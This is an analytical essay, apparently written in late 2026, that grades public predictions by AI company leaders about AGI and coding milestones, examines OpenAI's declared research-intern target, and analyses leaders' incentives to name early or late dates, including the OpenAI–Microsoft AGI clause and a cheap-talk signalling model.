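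Some of that difference is unavoidable. If an event has a constant hazard rate, the wait can be far from the median even when the forecaster knows the rate exactly. There is a 16 percent chance that the wait is less than a quarter of the median, and a 4 percent chance that it is less than a seventeenth. A benchmark score is much less random in this way, so being off by a factor of four on MATH is arguably a worse mistake than being off by a factor of four on the Olympiad.

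The trends did at least give some warning. By the end of 2025, models had passed the FrontierMath score that Todd had expected for the end of 2026, and he raised his forecasts. Between August 2025 and June 2026, the median Metaculus forecast for when a Millennium problem would be solved moved four months later, while models were on their way to solving nearly all of FrontierMath. Todd's own estimate was low because he thought that solving a hard problem with a known answer might be a long way from having a new idea. His doubt was reasonable, and no benchmark made of solved problems could have settled it in advance.

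## What have AI company leaders predicted, and how did it turn out?

Most surveyed researchers and panellists expected AI to progress more slowly than it did. Company leaders can see models that outsiders can't, and they have usually named earlier dates. The table gives some of their best-known predictions, with outcomes as of early December 2026. In the table, a "possibility" is a statement that uses "may" or "might" and gives no probability.

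| Who and when | Claim | Kind | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shane Legg, since at least 2011 | AGI around 2028 | Forecast | Open |
| Elon Musk, April 2024 | AI smarter than any one human by around the end of 2025 | Forecast | Missed |
| Sam Altman, January 2025 | First AI agents join the workforce in 2025 | Possibility | Small effect in 2025, larger in 2026 |
| Dario Amodei, March 2025 | AI writes 90 percent of code in three to six months | Forecast | Missed on most readings, largely true at Anthropic by January 2026 |
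| Anthropic, March 2025 | Powerful AI in late 2026 or early 2027 | Forecast | Open |
| Demis Hassabis, 2025 | AGI in three to five years | Forecast | Open |
| OpenAI, October 2025 | Automated research intern by September 2026 | Target | OpenAI declared it met |
| OpenAI, October 2025 | Automated AI researcher by March 2028 | Target | Open |
| OpenAI, 2025 | Very small discoveries in 2026, more significant ones from 2028 | Forecast | Significant ones came in 2026 |
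| Dario Amodei, January 2026 | AI does most or all of software engineering in six to twelve months | Possibility | Open until January 2027 |

### Musk on AI smarter than any human

Elon Musk runs the carmaker Tesla and founded the AI company xAI. In April 2024 he told Nicolai Tangen, the head of Norway's sovereign wealth fund, that AI would be smarter than any one human "probably around the end of next year", as Morris reported in *Elon Musk predicts AI will be smarter than humans by next year* (2024). According to BusinessLIVE (2024), he also said in the interview that AGI, defined as AI smarter than the smartest human, was "probably next year, within two years". He thus gave two deadlines, around December 2025 and April 2026.

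Jessica Taylor's *2025 in AI predictions*, part of a yearly series that grades old predictions and collects new ones, includes a version of this claim. Taylor graded it "mostly false" and added that AI's uneven abilities make it hard to judge. Whether AI systems are smarter than any human depends on which tasks one counts. In July 2025 they reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, but that same year the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, whom Taylor also quotes, gave 2028 as his median date for AI that could do a small business's taxes from start to finish, including chasing missing receipts.

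In 2025 Musk predicted a more capable system, at a later date. He said digital superintelligence, which he defined as "smarter than any human at anything", might come that year and, if not, would come in 2026 "for sure". That wording left no room for bad luck, as "probably" would have. With less than four weeks of 2026 left, no known system fits his description.

### Amodei and Anthropic on code and powerful AI

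Amodei's prediction that AI would be writing 90 percent of code by September 2025 has received three different verdicts. Redwood Research's verdict depended on which Anthropic code it counted. In January 2026, Fortune called the prediction "largely true" at Anthropic, though the article gave the window as six to nine months, when the original was three to six. Taylor graded it false "in the relevant sense", arguing that the number of lines is not a relevant measure.

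By then, AI was writing more than 90 percent of some engineers' code. Another article in Fortune (2026) quoted an OpenAI researcher known online as Roon, who wrote "100%, I don't write code anymore". Roon's post shows what was possible for one person, but people who have stopped writing code are more likely to post about it than people who haven't.

Amodei made a more ambitious prediction at the World Economic Forum in Davos that month. Rahul M's *'We're 6-12 Months Away From AI Doing Everything Software Engineers Do'* (2026) quotes him as saying "I think… I don't know… we might be six to twelve months away" from a model doing "most, maybe all" of what software engineers do, end to end. He hedged so much that this is hardly a forecast, but the article's headline leaves the hedges out.

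Doing a software engineer's job "end to end" is also much harder than writing code, because engineers have to work out what to build, check that it works and fix it when it fails. The AI Futures Project's automated coder is a similar milestone, which Daniel Kokotajlo estimated in August 2026 would arrive in the spring of 2028. Amodei's prediction has until January 2027 to come true. Data OpenAI published in September suggest that AI had not reached the milestone at the company by the summer, because agents still needed frequent human help on tasks that would take a person most of a working day.

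Anthropic's best-known prediction comes from a March 2025 submission to the White House, in which the company said it expected powerful AI "in late 2026 or early 2027". According to the definition in Taylor's list, powerful AI would match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, use every interface available to a person doing digital work, reason on its own through tasks lasting hours, days or weeks, and be able to interact with the physical world.

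The predicted period has now begun. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is strong evidence for the first ability in mathematics, but a mathematician steered the work, and the definition requires that ability in most disciplines. In 2025, Amodei gave a slightly later date, saying that AI better than almost all humans at almost all tasks was "quite likely" in two to three years, or by 2028.

### Hassabis and Legg on AGI

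Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has given several estimates of when AGI will arrive. At a Wall Street Journal event in May 2023, he said it could be a few years away, maybe within a decade. In 2025 he said three to five years in the interview that Taylor quotes, five to ten years at a briefing for reporters, and a 50% chance by 2030 on Lex Fridman's podcast. Since 2030 is within or at the edge of each range, the differences may come mostly from rounding in conversation rather than changes of mind.

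He has also set a demanding test for AGI. As Taylor quotes him, it should be able to invent its own hypotheses about science, not just prove existing ones. His examples were coming up with a new Riemann hypothesis and discovering relativity with the information Einstein had. Claude's part in the November proof doesn't meet this test, because Bernhard Riemann proposed the hypothesis in 1859.

Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind with Hassabis, uses a lower bar. He defines "minimal AGI" as a system that can do the kinds of cognitive tasks people typically can. At the end of 2011 he wrote on his blog that his prediction was unchanged, with 2025 as the most likely year and 2028 as the mean. He has since said that AGI has a 50 percent chance of arriving by 2028, and in 2025, according to Taylor's list, he remarked that this now meant within the next three years.

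A date that stays the same for fourteen years looks like a forecast that never changed, but keeping it required new evidence. Suppose that in 2011 someone gave AGI a 30 percent chance by the end of 2025 and a 50 percent chance by the end of 2028. If the only thing that person learned by the end of 2025 was that AGI had not arrived, the chance of its arriving by 2028 would be

(50 − 30) / (100 − 30) = 29 percent

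To get back to 50 percent, the person would need evidence 2.5 times as likely if AGI comes by 2028 as if it doesn't. Progress in language models could reasonably have provided that. Legg's date looks more plausible now than most survey forecasts, but it hasn't yet come true, and if AGI arrived in 2032, his forecast of even odds would still have been reasonable.

### OpenAI on agents and discoveries

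In a January 2025 blog post, *Reflections*, Sam Altman wrote that in 2025 "we may see the first AI agents 'join the workforce'" and materially change what companies produce. (An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a code editor.) The first half of the claim would be true if even a handful of companies used agents.

It is doubtful that the second half of the prediction came true in 2025, even at OpenAI. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the median researcher there made only modest use of coding agents at the start of 2026. Before June, agents across the research organisation ran for fewer total hours than people worked. By August, they ran for about three times as many. If exceeding human working hours counts as joining the workforce, agents did so at OpenAI about half a year late.

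Altman also said in 2025 that AGI would probably arrive during the current US president's term, which ends in January 2029. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work.

In one case OpenAI's date was too late. In a 2025 statement on Taylor's list, the company expected AI to make "very small discoveries" in 2026 and was "pretty confident" of more significant ones in 2028 and beyond. Its Navier–Stokes proof came in September 2026, and a rival's model helped prove the Riemann hypothesis two months later. The statement didn't rule out earlier success, but anyone planning around it would have expected results of this size more than a year later than they came.

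### The automated research intern

OpenAI's target of an automated research intern has the fullest public record of any prediction in the table, from first announcement to declared success.

Altman and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, announced two research goals in a livestream on 28 October 2025, transcribed as *Sam, Jakub, and Wojciech on the future of OpenAI with audience Q&A* (2025). By September 2026 OpenAI wanted AI research interns that could "meaningfully accelerate our researchers" by using a large amount of computing power. By March 2028 it wanted a fully automated AI researcher that could deliver larger research projects on its own. Pachocki called the dates "internal goals" around which the company planned its research, and warned that they might be quite wrong.

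Altman said the company thought it "plausible" that it would have an intern-level assistant by September, but added that "we have set goals and missed them miserably before". On X he wrote that the intern would run on hundreds of thousands of GPUs, the chips used to train and run AI models. This was a properly hedged target. But "plausible" could mean anything from 20 to 80 percent, and an outsider could not have used either man's description to check whether OpenAI had succeeded.

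The definition became more specific over the following months. In March 2026, Pachocki described the intern as a system that could take over work that would take a person a few days, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's chief scientist trusts AI with experiments*. Asked how he would know that OpenAI had built one, in the podcast interview *OpenAI’s Chief Scientist on Continual Learning Hype, RL Beyond Code* (published in April 2026), Pachocki said an intern differs from a full researcher in how long it can work mostly on its own and how specific its instructions must be. He didn't expect a system in 2026 that could act on an instruction like "go solve alignment". For particular technical ideas, such as a different way to run an evaluation, he thought OpenAI already had the pieces and mostly needed to put them together.

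By the summer, some staff thought the target was close. Noam Brown, a senior OpenAI researcher, told The Information that he would choose the company's GPT-5.6 model over a human research intern for most tasks.

On 6 September OpenAI said it had reached its goal of building a research intern "according to our measurements". It defined a research intern as a system that does clearly specified research work under human direction, including tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI itself set the target, wrote the definition, collected the data and judged the result.

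OpenAI doesn't seem to have weakened its definition at the last moment, since the September version is close to what Pachocki said in March. But unlike the October wording, it doesn't include speeding up OpenAI's researchers or the number of chips. OpenAI addresses the speed-up separately, saying its findings are consistent with the impression of many of its staff that agents are meaningfully accelerating research.

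Most of the data OpenAI published with the announcement measure how much its researchers use agents. By mid-August, the median researcher used more than $600 of computation a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the top tenth by usage each used more than $7,000. The research organisation used 3.1 "agent-workdays" for every workday of human labour.

Kahn's *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (2026) describes the last figure as more than three days of research output for every day that people work. But OpenAI counted running time, not output, and an agent-workday is eight hours. An agent running around the clock logs three agent-workdays a day, so OpenAI would get roughly 3.1 if each researcher kept one agent running constantly. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* similarly says that the figure measures how much work OpenAI gives to agents, not how many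 researchers they could replace.

Other measures are closer to research itself. The number of experiments per active experimenter reached its highest level since tracking began in January 2025, but OpenAI notes that its computing power also grew a lot in that period. Attendance fell at the office hours that several teams held to help researchers with technical problems, and one team stopped holding them. High-level planning was still a tiny share of what agents produced.

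The most useful evidence is how often agents succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them. OpenAI reports that success rates generally rose between January and July at several levels of difficulty. An AI classifier judged whether each task had succeeded, and OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. If agents failed at most of those, the reported rates would be too high. In the last six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. These interventions are consistent with a definition that includes human direction, but the tasks are much shorter than the few days the definition mentions.

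*'We now have an AI research intern'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Tejal Patwardhan, a research lead at OpenAI, told the company's developer conference on 29 September that its models now completed more than a third of day-long research tasks without human help. A human intern who needed help with up to two-thirds of such tasks might still be useful. Whether that counts as "intern-level" is subjective, because human interns differ so much.

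A stricter definition could give a different result. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, estimated a 43 percent chance that the announcement satisfied a milestone requiring an "autonomous" system. So a reasonable forecaster could read everything OpenAI had published and still be unsure whether it had reached the milestone.

By OpenAI's own definition, the claim is credible and the company met its target on time. That is a success for a target set eleven months ahead, although OpenAI set the date before it gave the definition. At the developers' conference, Altman said the company had *predicted* the result a year earlier. In October 2025, however, he had called it a plausible goal that OpenAI might miss, so calling it a prediction overstates the confidence the company expressed at the time.

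OpenAI has kept its March 2028 target and says it is making "strong progress". Kahn describes the automated researcher as a system that could set its own research questions and run experiments with less human supervision. According to The Decoder, OpenAI plans a system of many agents that can tackle problems in mathematics, physics, biology and chemistry, and even economics and politics. These descriptions are broad, so the same dispute is likely in 2028 unless OpenAI first publishes a test. For example, it could name a set of month-long research projects and say what share the system must finish without help and who will grade them.

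### What Altman meant by "too ambitious"

In August 2026, Altman told the podcaster David Senra that "we've all been too ambitious on timelines". The remark could be taken for an admission that AI was improving more slowly than he had expected. Asianet Newsable presented it as Altman's belief that AI companies might have overestimated the industry's pace of growth.

In context, Altman seems to have meant something narrower. Senra had asked about a prediction by Tobi Lütke, who runs the online shopping company Shopify, that 2026 would be the year when every business was up for grabs. Altman doubted it, according to The Next Web's *Sam Altman says AI still has not had its iPhone moment*. He had expected GPT-4 to disrupt software businesses soon after its release in 2023, but people kept buying from the same companies and working in the same ways. Asianet Newsable quotes him more fully, as saying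 that "even with this incredible technology, society and the economy will adapt more slowly".

He was therefore talking about AI's economic effects, not its capabilities. He was as optimistic as ever about capabilities, saying that the smartest people were about as smart as the smartest models and that the models would soon be smarter. He compared the present to the years before the iPhone, when most of the technology already existed but nobody had made the right product. As The Next Web points out, he didn't say which of OpenAI's own forecasts he now considers wrong, so his remark doesn't show whether any prediction in the table was right. The prediction closest to his remark is his own suggestion that agents would materially change what companies produce in 2025.

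Amodei also distinguishes between when human-level AI arrives and when it spreads through society. According to Fortune's January article on his prediction about code, he thinks it will displace only half of entry-level knowledge workers within five years because it will take a while to spread. A leader can therefore be right about when a capability arrives but wrong by years about its effects.

### Why Taylor and Todd disagree

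At the end of 2025, Taylor concluded that predictions about that year had mostly overestimated AI's progress. Ten months later, Benjamin Todd concluded that almost everyone had underestimated progress over the previous 18 months. Todd thinks company leaders were the main exception, and were only slightly too optimistic. He thinks someone who took their "six months" to mean six to 18 months would have done pretty well.

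These verdicts conflict less than they seem to, partly because they cover different people. Taylor graded 12 predictions about 2025. Nine were false, or mostly or probably false, because AI advanced less than predicted. One was partly correct, one was correct, and Taylor's own was false because AI advanced more than predicted. Only two of the 12, Musk's and Amodei's, came from the head of a leading AI company. The others came from researchers, commentators and anonymous accounts, so the list contains little evidence about company leaders.

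Taylor also chose the predictions for convenience, with a preference for specific claims about the near future, and acknowledges a selection effect, because people who expect little to happen next year rarely announce it. Suppose ten people expect the same breakthrough, the first after one year, the second after two, and so on up to ten, and it comes after five. On average, they are about right. But if only the two who expect it soonest make their predictions public, all the public predictions will be too early.

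Todd's comparison relies heavily on LEAP, whose panellists all received the same questions. Company leaders choose what to predict, so their record and the panel's don't cover the same questions. Leaders might look better or worse if they had to answer the panel's questions.

The two writers also count misses differently. Taylor asks whether the event had happened by the predicted date, while Todd's rule is about how late it was. Suppose a leader predicts that six events will each happen within six months, and each takes 12. Taylor would mark all six predictions false, but they would all fit Todd's rule, and a listener who knew the rule could have planned for the delays.

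This matters most for short-term predictions, because a delay of a few months is enough to make them false. Amodei told Patel in 2026 that the technology had advanced about as he expected, "plus or minus a year or two here and there". That is an excellent record for predictions about the next decade, but a six-month prediction that comes true two years late has taken five times as long as he said.

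Todd's rule is also hard to apply to longer horizons, because he stated it only for six months. Six months turning into as many as 18 could mean adding up to a year or multiplying by up to three. The two versions hardly differ for Amodei's prediction about code, and Fortune's verdict came within either limit, ten months after he spoke. Musk's prediction, made in April 2024, had a horizon of about 20 months. Adding a year extends it to the end of 2026, which he is about to miss, whereas multiplying by three extends it to the spring of 2029, more than two years from now.

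The results also depended on when the predictions were graded. In one prediction on Taylor's list, Aidan McLau gave a 60 percent chance that one of OpenAI's "o-series" models would solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2025. Taylor correctly marked it false. In September 2026 a different OpenAI system solved one, so McLau was a little over eight months early about AI in general. The researchers surveyed in December 2024 gave even odds of such a success by about 2054. Their forecast was much further off, but nobody could have marked it false at the end of 2025.

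Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, also looks better with hindsight. In 2025 he predicted that AI would probably produce "world-class mathematicians" within a year. Todd names him as one of the few people who foresaw AI's progress in mathematics, citing a July 2025 forecast that the AI critic Gary Marcus called "pure fantasy". By October 2026 AI had solved hundreds of open problems. Taylor had listed Schmidt's prediction but had not yet graded it, because its deadline had not passed.

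Whether a prediction counts as correct depends on the criteria used to judge it. Taylor and Fortune disagree about the 90 percent prediction partly because Taylor wanted a measure of how much programming AI had taken over, while Fortune accepted the share of code at one company. If Todd counts that prediction as a few months late and Taylor counts it as false, both can be applying their own criteria correctly.

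A reader of Taylor's list suggested using a program to collect and grade every casual prediction by about 100 prominent people in AI. That would prevent the person compiling the list from choosing memorable failures or successes. It would still miss private predictions, and someone would have to define "smarter than any human."

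## What do leaders gain by naming an early date, and what by naming a late one?

When the leader of an AI company names a date for a breakthrough, investors, staff, customers, legislators and rivals all hear it. Each group may react in a way that helps the company, but an early date encourages some of those reactions and a late date encourages others. The table lists the listener and the gain for each incentive.

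| Date named | Who hears it | What they may conclude | What the leader gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | Investors | The payoff is close enough to buy in now | More capital, at a higher share price |
| Early | Researchers looking for a job | The work that matters is happening here | Easier hiring |
| Early | Business customers | Competitors who adopt AI first will pull ahead | Earlier and larger contracts |
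| Early | Governments | Another country could get there first | Power supply, permits and public money |
| Early | The company's own staff | The goal is within reach | More effort and fewer resignations |
| Late | Legislators | There is time to study the matter | Fewer rules for now |
| Late | The public | Jobs are safe for some years | Less protest |
| Late | Rival companies | There is nothing here to copy yet | A longer lead |
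| Late | Shareholders | Results will come slowly | Results that beat expectations |
| Late | Journalists and others who keep score | There is nothing to check for years | No missed promise on record |

A leader doesn't have to say anything false to get these benefits. If a leader says AGI will arrive in 2028, the audience will react the same way whether the leader believes that or privately expects it in 2035. But an early date can also delay sales, because a customer who expects a far better system next year may put off buying this year's.

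### What an early date is worth

A leader's gain from naming an early date is easiest to calculate with investors. Suppose they think a company will be worth $1 trillion on the day it builds AGI, and they want a return of 20 percent a year for the risk. The company is worth $335 billion to them today if they expect AGI in six years, and $579 billion if they expect it in three. Investors who believe the earlier date should therefore pay 73 percent more for a company with the same technology.

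AI companies have made spending commitments they could meet only by growing very fast. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* reports that Anthropic has promised to spend $900.9 billion, mostly on computing, with about half of it due through 2030. Its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 was $33 billion.

The prospectus, the document a company publishes before selling shares to the public, also reports that Claude made 90 percent of the contributions to Anthropic's codebase in September 2026. Amodei had predicted that figure for code a year earlier. When a company sells AI that writes code, a prediction about how much code AI will write also advertises its product.

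To persuade governments, leaders usually argue that another country may get there first. *As OpenAI restructures, Microsoft locks in long-term gains* (Nolan, 2025) describes a submission in which OpenAI urged the United States to add 100 gigawatts of energy capacity a year. The United States added 51 gigawatts in 2024 and China added 429, a difference OpenAI called an "electron gap". Power plants take years to build, so the request is urgent only if AI will need the electricity soon.

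Naming an early date also helps leaders motivate staff. *How to think about the AI gods* (VandeHei, 2026) summarises a book by the journalist Kevin Roose, which reports that Amodei used to give every new employee *The Making of the Atomic Bomb*. The scientists in that book were racing to build a weapon before Nazi Germany could. The comparison would motivate people much less if AGI were thirty years away.

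### What a late date is worth

In 2014 Mark Zuckerberg, who runs the company now called Meta, invited Musk to a meeting, hoping to persuade him to tone down his warnings about AI. According to the journalist Cade Metz, Zuckerberg didn't want lawmakers to think that companies like his would harm the world. He was worried about talk of danger rather than dates, but legislators are less likely to act on a danger that seems decades away. Anthropic, which talks about danger a great deal, warns in its prospectus that its public positions on AI safety could bring "political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action", according to Protos' *LIVE*.

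Competition gives leaders a reason not to name any date. A rumour of a rival's result was enough to prompt OpenAI's attempt on the Millennium problems. A company that hints at a result within months may start a similar race, so the leaders with the best evidence for an early date may lose the most by naming one.

Shareholders punish disappointment, so managers have a reason to set expectations they can beat. Cyprus Mail's *AI safety concerns and mounting losses shadow Anthropic’s landmark IPO* (2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue in the second quarter was 1,368 percent higher than a year earlier, and that the company warned investors this growth rate could decline.

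Fear of becoming known for missed promises may be a weaker incentive than it seems. In *Promises are cheap*, Marcus recalls that in 2019 Musk promised a million robotaxis for 2020 and later moved the date to 2026. Tesla's shares still traded at nearly 400 times earnings when Marcus wrote, so investors had evidently not punished Musk much for the delay.

### Which company is speaking?

The value of an early date depends on how a company makes its money. The Daily Star's *OpenAI’s AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract* puts the planned capital spending of Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle at more than $700 billion in one year. Those companies can pay for some of it from their older businesses. A start-up that wants to keep up has to raise money from outsiders, and an early date helps persuade them.

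A profitable conglomerate can raise most of the capital it needs without naming an early date. Naming one may attract regulators, or suggest that AI will soon replace the company's older products. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, told *Wired* in June 2023 that he was "not at all worried about AGI showing up, or showing up fast". But incentives can differ within a company. Marcus criticises Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, for making big promises to the *Financial Times*. The head of a division competes for budget, staff and customers, so his incentives are closer to a start-up's.

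A chip seller gets paid when its customers build data centres, whether or not AGI arrives on time. It needs them to believe that AI will keep improving and that they have to keep buying, but it gains little from any particular date for AGI. Jensen Huang, who runs the chip company Nvidia, told an audience in 2023 that AI's reasoning capability was "two to three years out". That is soon enough to justify buying chips now. Reasoning arrived sooner than he predicted, when OpenAI released the first reasoning model in September 2024.

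A company about to list its shares has the most complicated mix of incentives. Anthropic filed its prospectus on 26 October (Anthropic, 2026). Cyprus Mail reported that some investors were valuing the company at about $1.5 trillion, down from roughly $2 trillion a week earlier. Each of the seven founders planned to sell 3,378,378 shares, so every extra dollar on the share price would bring each founder about $3.4 million. That gives them a strong motive to impress investors, although they have made non-binding pledges to give away 80 percent of their shares.

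Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, sees two conflicting messages in the company's prospectus. The core business plan it describes is recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps build better AI, and Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals without it. But the document mentions the risk of human extinction only briefly, and Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic wants to sound as much like a normal company as possible. Investors have to believe both that the technology will change the world soon enough to justify the share price and that the stock is safe to own. A listed company must also consider its legal liability for the predictions it makes.

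Mowshowitz also calculates that Anthropic still had $131 billion of the $141 billion it had raised. It was not desperate for cash, and wanted to raise more mainly to pay for the computing it had promised to buy.

### The AGI clause

In one case, declaring AGI would have directly moved money and rights from one company to another. When Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in 2019, OpenAI said it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft. According to OpenAI's later description of the terms, quoted by VentureBeat, the board of its nonprofit would decide when the company had attained AGI, as defined in OpenAI's charter. Microsoft's licences and other commercial terms would then exclude AGI.

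| Period | Who decided whether AGI had arrived | What the decision would change |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to October 2025 | OpenAI's board | Microsoft would have no rights to the AGI system |
| October 2025 to April 2026 | OpenAI, then an independent panel | Microsoft would lose its exclusive rights, its share of OpenAI's revenue and its access to research methods |
| Since April 2026 | Nobody | Nothing |

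The Decoder explains that the clause was originally meant to keep a very powerful technology out of commercial use. As OpenAI grew into a business, the clause also gave it a reason to declare AGI early and gave Microsoft a reason to want a late declaration. Nolan writes that Microsoft was reportedly worried OpenAI would declare AGI prematurely, based on one high-performing model. OpenAI could use the possibility of an early declaration as leverage without making one.

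A later agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft added a financial test for AGI. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) quotes a December 2024 report by The Information that AGI would count as achieved only when OpenAI had systems able to generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. The phrase "able to generate" left room for argument, but OpenAI didn't expect its first annual profit until 2029, so an early declaration would have been hard to defend. The contract's definition of AGI now differed from the one in OpenAI's charter, and a public remark that AGI was close did not commit the company to anything under the contract.

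The clause also made it harder for OpenAI to raise money, because an investor who may lose access to the best product has less reason to invest. By December 2024 OpenAI was discussing whether to remove the clause so that Microsoft would keep investing.

In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft signed new terms. OpenAI (2025) announced that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI. Microsoft's rights to models and products would run to 2032 and include models built after AGI. Its rights to research methods would end when the panel verified AGI or in 2030, whichever came first. Until the panel verified AGI, OpenAI would also keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue. That share was 20 percent, according to *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft*, so each $10 billion of revenue before verification cost OpenAI $2 billion. The deal left Microsoft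 with about 27 percent of OpenAI, so it would recover part of anything it lost to a declaration.

On 27 April 2026 the two companies removed the remaining incentive. Microsoft (2026) announced that OpenAI would go on paying through 2030, however far its technology had advanced by then. The percentage stayed the same, but the new terms put a cap on the total. Microsoft's licence would still run to 2032 but would no longer be exclusive. Willison concludes that the clause no longer has any effect. The Standard's *OpenAI, Microsoft agree to cap revenue-sharing at US$38 billion, The Information reports* adds that the cap could help OpenAI's pitch to investors before a stock market listing.

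Two companies with opposite interests in when AGI would arrive had spent years trying to define it precisely enough for a contract. They first let one party decide whether it had arrived, then tied the definition to profits, then gave the decision to outside experts, and finally stopped making money depend on it.

### How much can an interested speaker convey?

Most public predictions of AGI are *cheap talk*, meaning that the speaker gives up nothing by making them and nobody can check them at the time. In 1982 the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel worked out how much information such statements can carry when the speaker and the listener want different things.

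In their best-known example, the truth t lies between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and only the speaker knows it. The listener wants to believe t, while the speaker wants the listener to believe t + b, and both know b. Each loses the square of the distance between what the listener believes and what that person wants the listener to believe. To apply this to dates, suppose everyone agrees that a breakthrough will come within ten years. If 0 means that it is ten years away and 1 means that it is about to happen, a leader with a b of 0.1 wants it to seem one year closer than it is.

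Listeners can't rely on an exact date from a leader who wants them to expect the breakthrough a year too early. If they took the date at face value, a leader who expected the breakthrough in five years would say four. If they understood this and added the year back, the leader would have to say three to make them believe four. Listeners would then add two years, and the leader would exaggerate further, until they could learn nothing from the date.

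Vague messages can work, because switching from "far" to "near" changes the listener's belief by more than the leader wants. Suppose the leader says "far" when t is below some point x and "near" when it is above. A listener who hears "far" believes x/2, the middle of that range, and one who hears "near" believes (1 + x)/2. At the dividing point the leader must be indifferent between the two messages, so the belief the leader wants, x + b, must be halfway between them:

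x + b = ½ [x/2 + (1 + x)/2], which gives x = ½ − 2b

With b = 0.1, the dividing point is 0.3, which corresponds to seven years away. "Far" means later than that, and "near" means sooner. A leader who expects the breakthrough in eight years would like listeners to believe seven. Saying "far" makes them believe eight and a half, and saying "near" makes them believe three and a half. Eight and a half is closer to seven, so the leader honestly says "far".

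No more than two messages can work for this leader. Each range has to be 4b longer than the one below it, so three ranges would have lengths L, L + 4b and L + 8b. These must add up to 1, which is possible only if 12b is less than 1, but when b is 0.1, 12b is 1.2. If b reaches 0.25, x falls to zero and there is no room for "far". The listener therefore learns nothing from a leader who wants to shift the date by two and a half years or more within a ten-year window.

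The two messages still cut the listener's typical (root-mean-square) error from 2.9 years to 1.8. A leader who wants the breakthrough to seem a year further away can credibly say "within three years", but one who wants it to seem a year closer can credibly say only "within seven". Listeners can therefore learn more from an early date when the speaker has a reason to name a late one.

The model leaves out several things that matter for AI companies:

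- Leaders speak more than once. Someone who will need to raise money again next year has a reason to protect a reputation for accuracy.
- People can check some statements later. A prediction about the next six months is less cheap than one about the 2030s, especially if a court might look at it.
- Listeners rarely know how far a leader wants to move them, and some take dates at face value.
- The speaker in the model knows the truth, but no leader knows when a breakthrough will come.
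- Several audiences often hear the same statement.

Speaking to several audiences at once can make a leader more honest. Suppose a leader wants investors to believe a date one year earlier than the truth, wants legislators to believe one a year later, and cares equally about both. If both groups hear the same date and believe it, the two biases cancel and the leader does best by telling the truth. In private meetings, though, the leader could give each group a different date. VandeHei reports that many of Altman's former colleagues complain that he tells different people different things, though the complaint is not specifically about dates.

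### Why an early date can be sincere

Even if no leader exaggerated, company leaders would name earlier dates than other researchers, because people who expect AGI soon are more likely to start a company to build it. For example, if a group of a hundred researchers includes two who expect AGI in each year from 2031 to 2080, the group's average date is in the mid-2050s. If only those who expect it by 2035 found companies, the ten founders' average date is 2033. That is more than twenty years earlier than the group's average, even though every founder is giving the date they believed before they had a company to promote.

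Investors also prefer founders who sound sure, and people who doubt an AI company's mission are less likely to apply for a job there or to stay. This selection may partly explain why Anthropic's staff expect a Nobel-level discovery by AI so much sooner than the public does, although they also see unreleased models and own shares, which could affect their forecasts too.

The leaders' known histories fit this account. In February 2015, months before OpenAI's founding, Altman wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. He didn't yet have an AI company to promote, though the remark doesn't show when he expected such a system. VandeHei describes Altman as having an unshakable belief in scaling, the idea that larger models trained with more computing power will keep getting better. Hassabis was deeply sceptical of it. A difference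 in honest belief would explain why Hassabis has tended to give later dates than Amodei, who shared Altman's belief in scaling.

Once the company exists, motivated reasoning can move its leader's date further, because people tend to examine unwelcome evidence more critically than welcome evidence. A new model's makers may take an unexpectedly high test score as a sign of what is coming, but if the score is low, they look for a bug and often find one. After many such judgements, the leader's expected date may be a year or two earlier than the evidence supports, even if everything he or she said was sincere. Someone whose business depends on AI staying modest can drift towards later dates in the same way.

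The founders could still be right despite this selection. Some of them expected fast progress because they understood something other researchers had missed, and AI has since advanced faster than most surveyed researchers expected.

### Is it hype?

Jessica Taylor, who now grades AI predictions every year, argued in 2019 that short timelines were largely a scam. She reasoned that leaders who ask for a lot of money have to claim their project is worth it, and an AI project is worth more if AGI is possible soon, so the need for funding leads them to name earlier dates. Her example was the Human Brain Project. Its founder predicted in 2009 that it would simulate a human brain within ten years, and it later received, by Taylor's figure, 1.3 billion euros from the European Union. Many people considered it a failure by 2013.

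Taylor's essay added two supporting arguments. The first is that fear of falling behind makes governments willing to spend, as it did in 1982 when Japan started a $400 million AI-building programme, which also failed. The second is that AI researchers punish people who voice doubts, as they did when they shunned the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus in the 1960s, so outsiders hear too few doubts.

Readers objected that someone could write an equally convincing essay about pressure towards *late* dates. Researchers who had lived through earlier collapses in AI funding feared another one, and saying that AGI was far off made them sound respectable. If someone can make an argument about motives whether or not a forecast is right, the argument is little evidence either way. Taylor replied that such arguments can still differ in quality, just as a court can hear both sides and find one case stronger.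 That is fair, but someone has to compare the pressures, and the essay described only those towards early dates.

Critics also wanted to keep the word "scam" for deliberate deception, and thought that much of what Taylor described was honest reporting of biased reasoning. Taylor answered that a pyramid scheme does damage whether or not its organiser is fully aware of lying. Someone deciding whether to believe a date may have reason to be similarly sceptical in both cases, but accusing a particular person of deception is very different from accusing them of bias.

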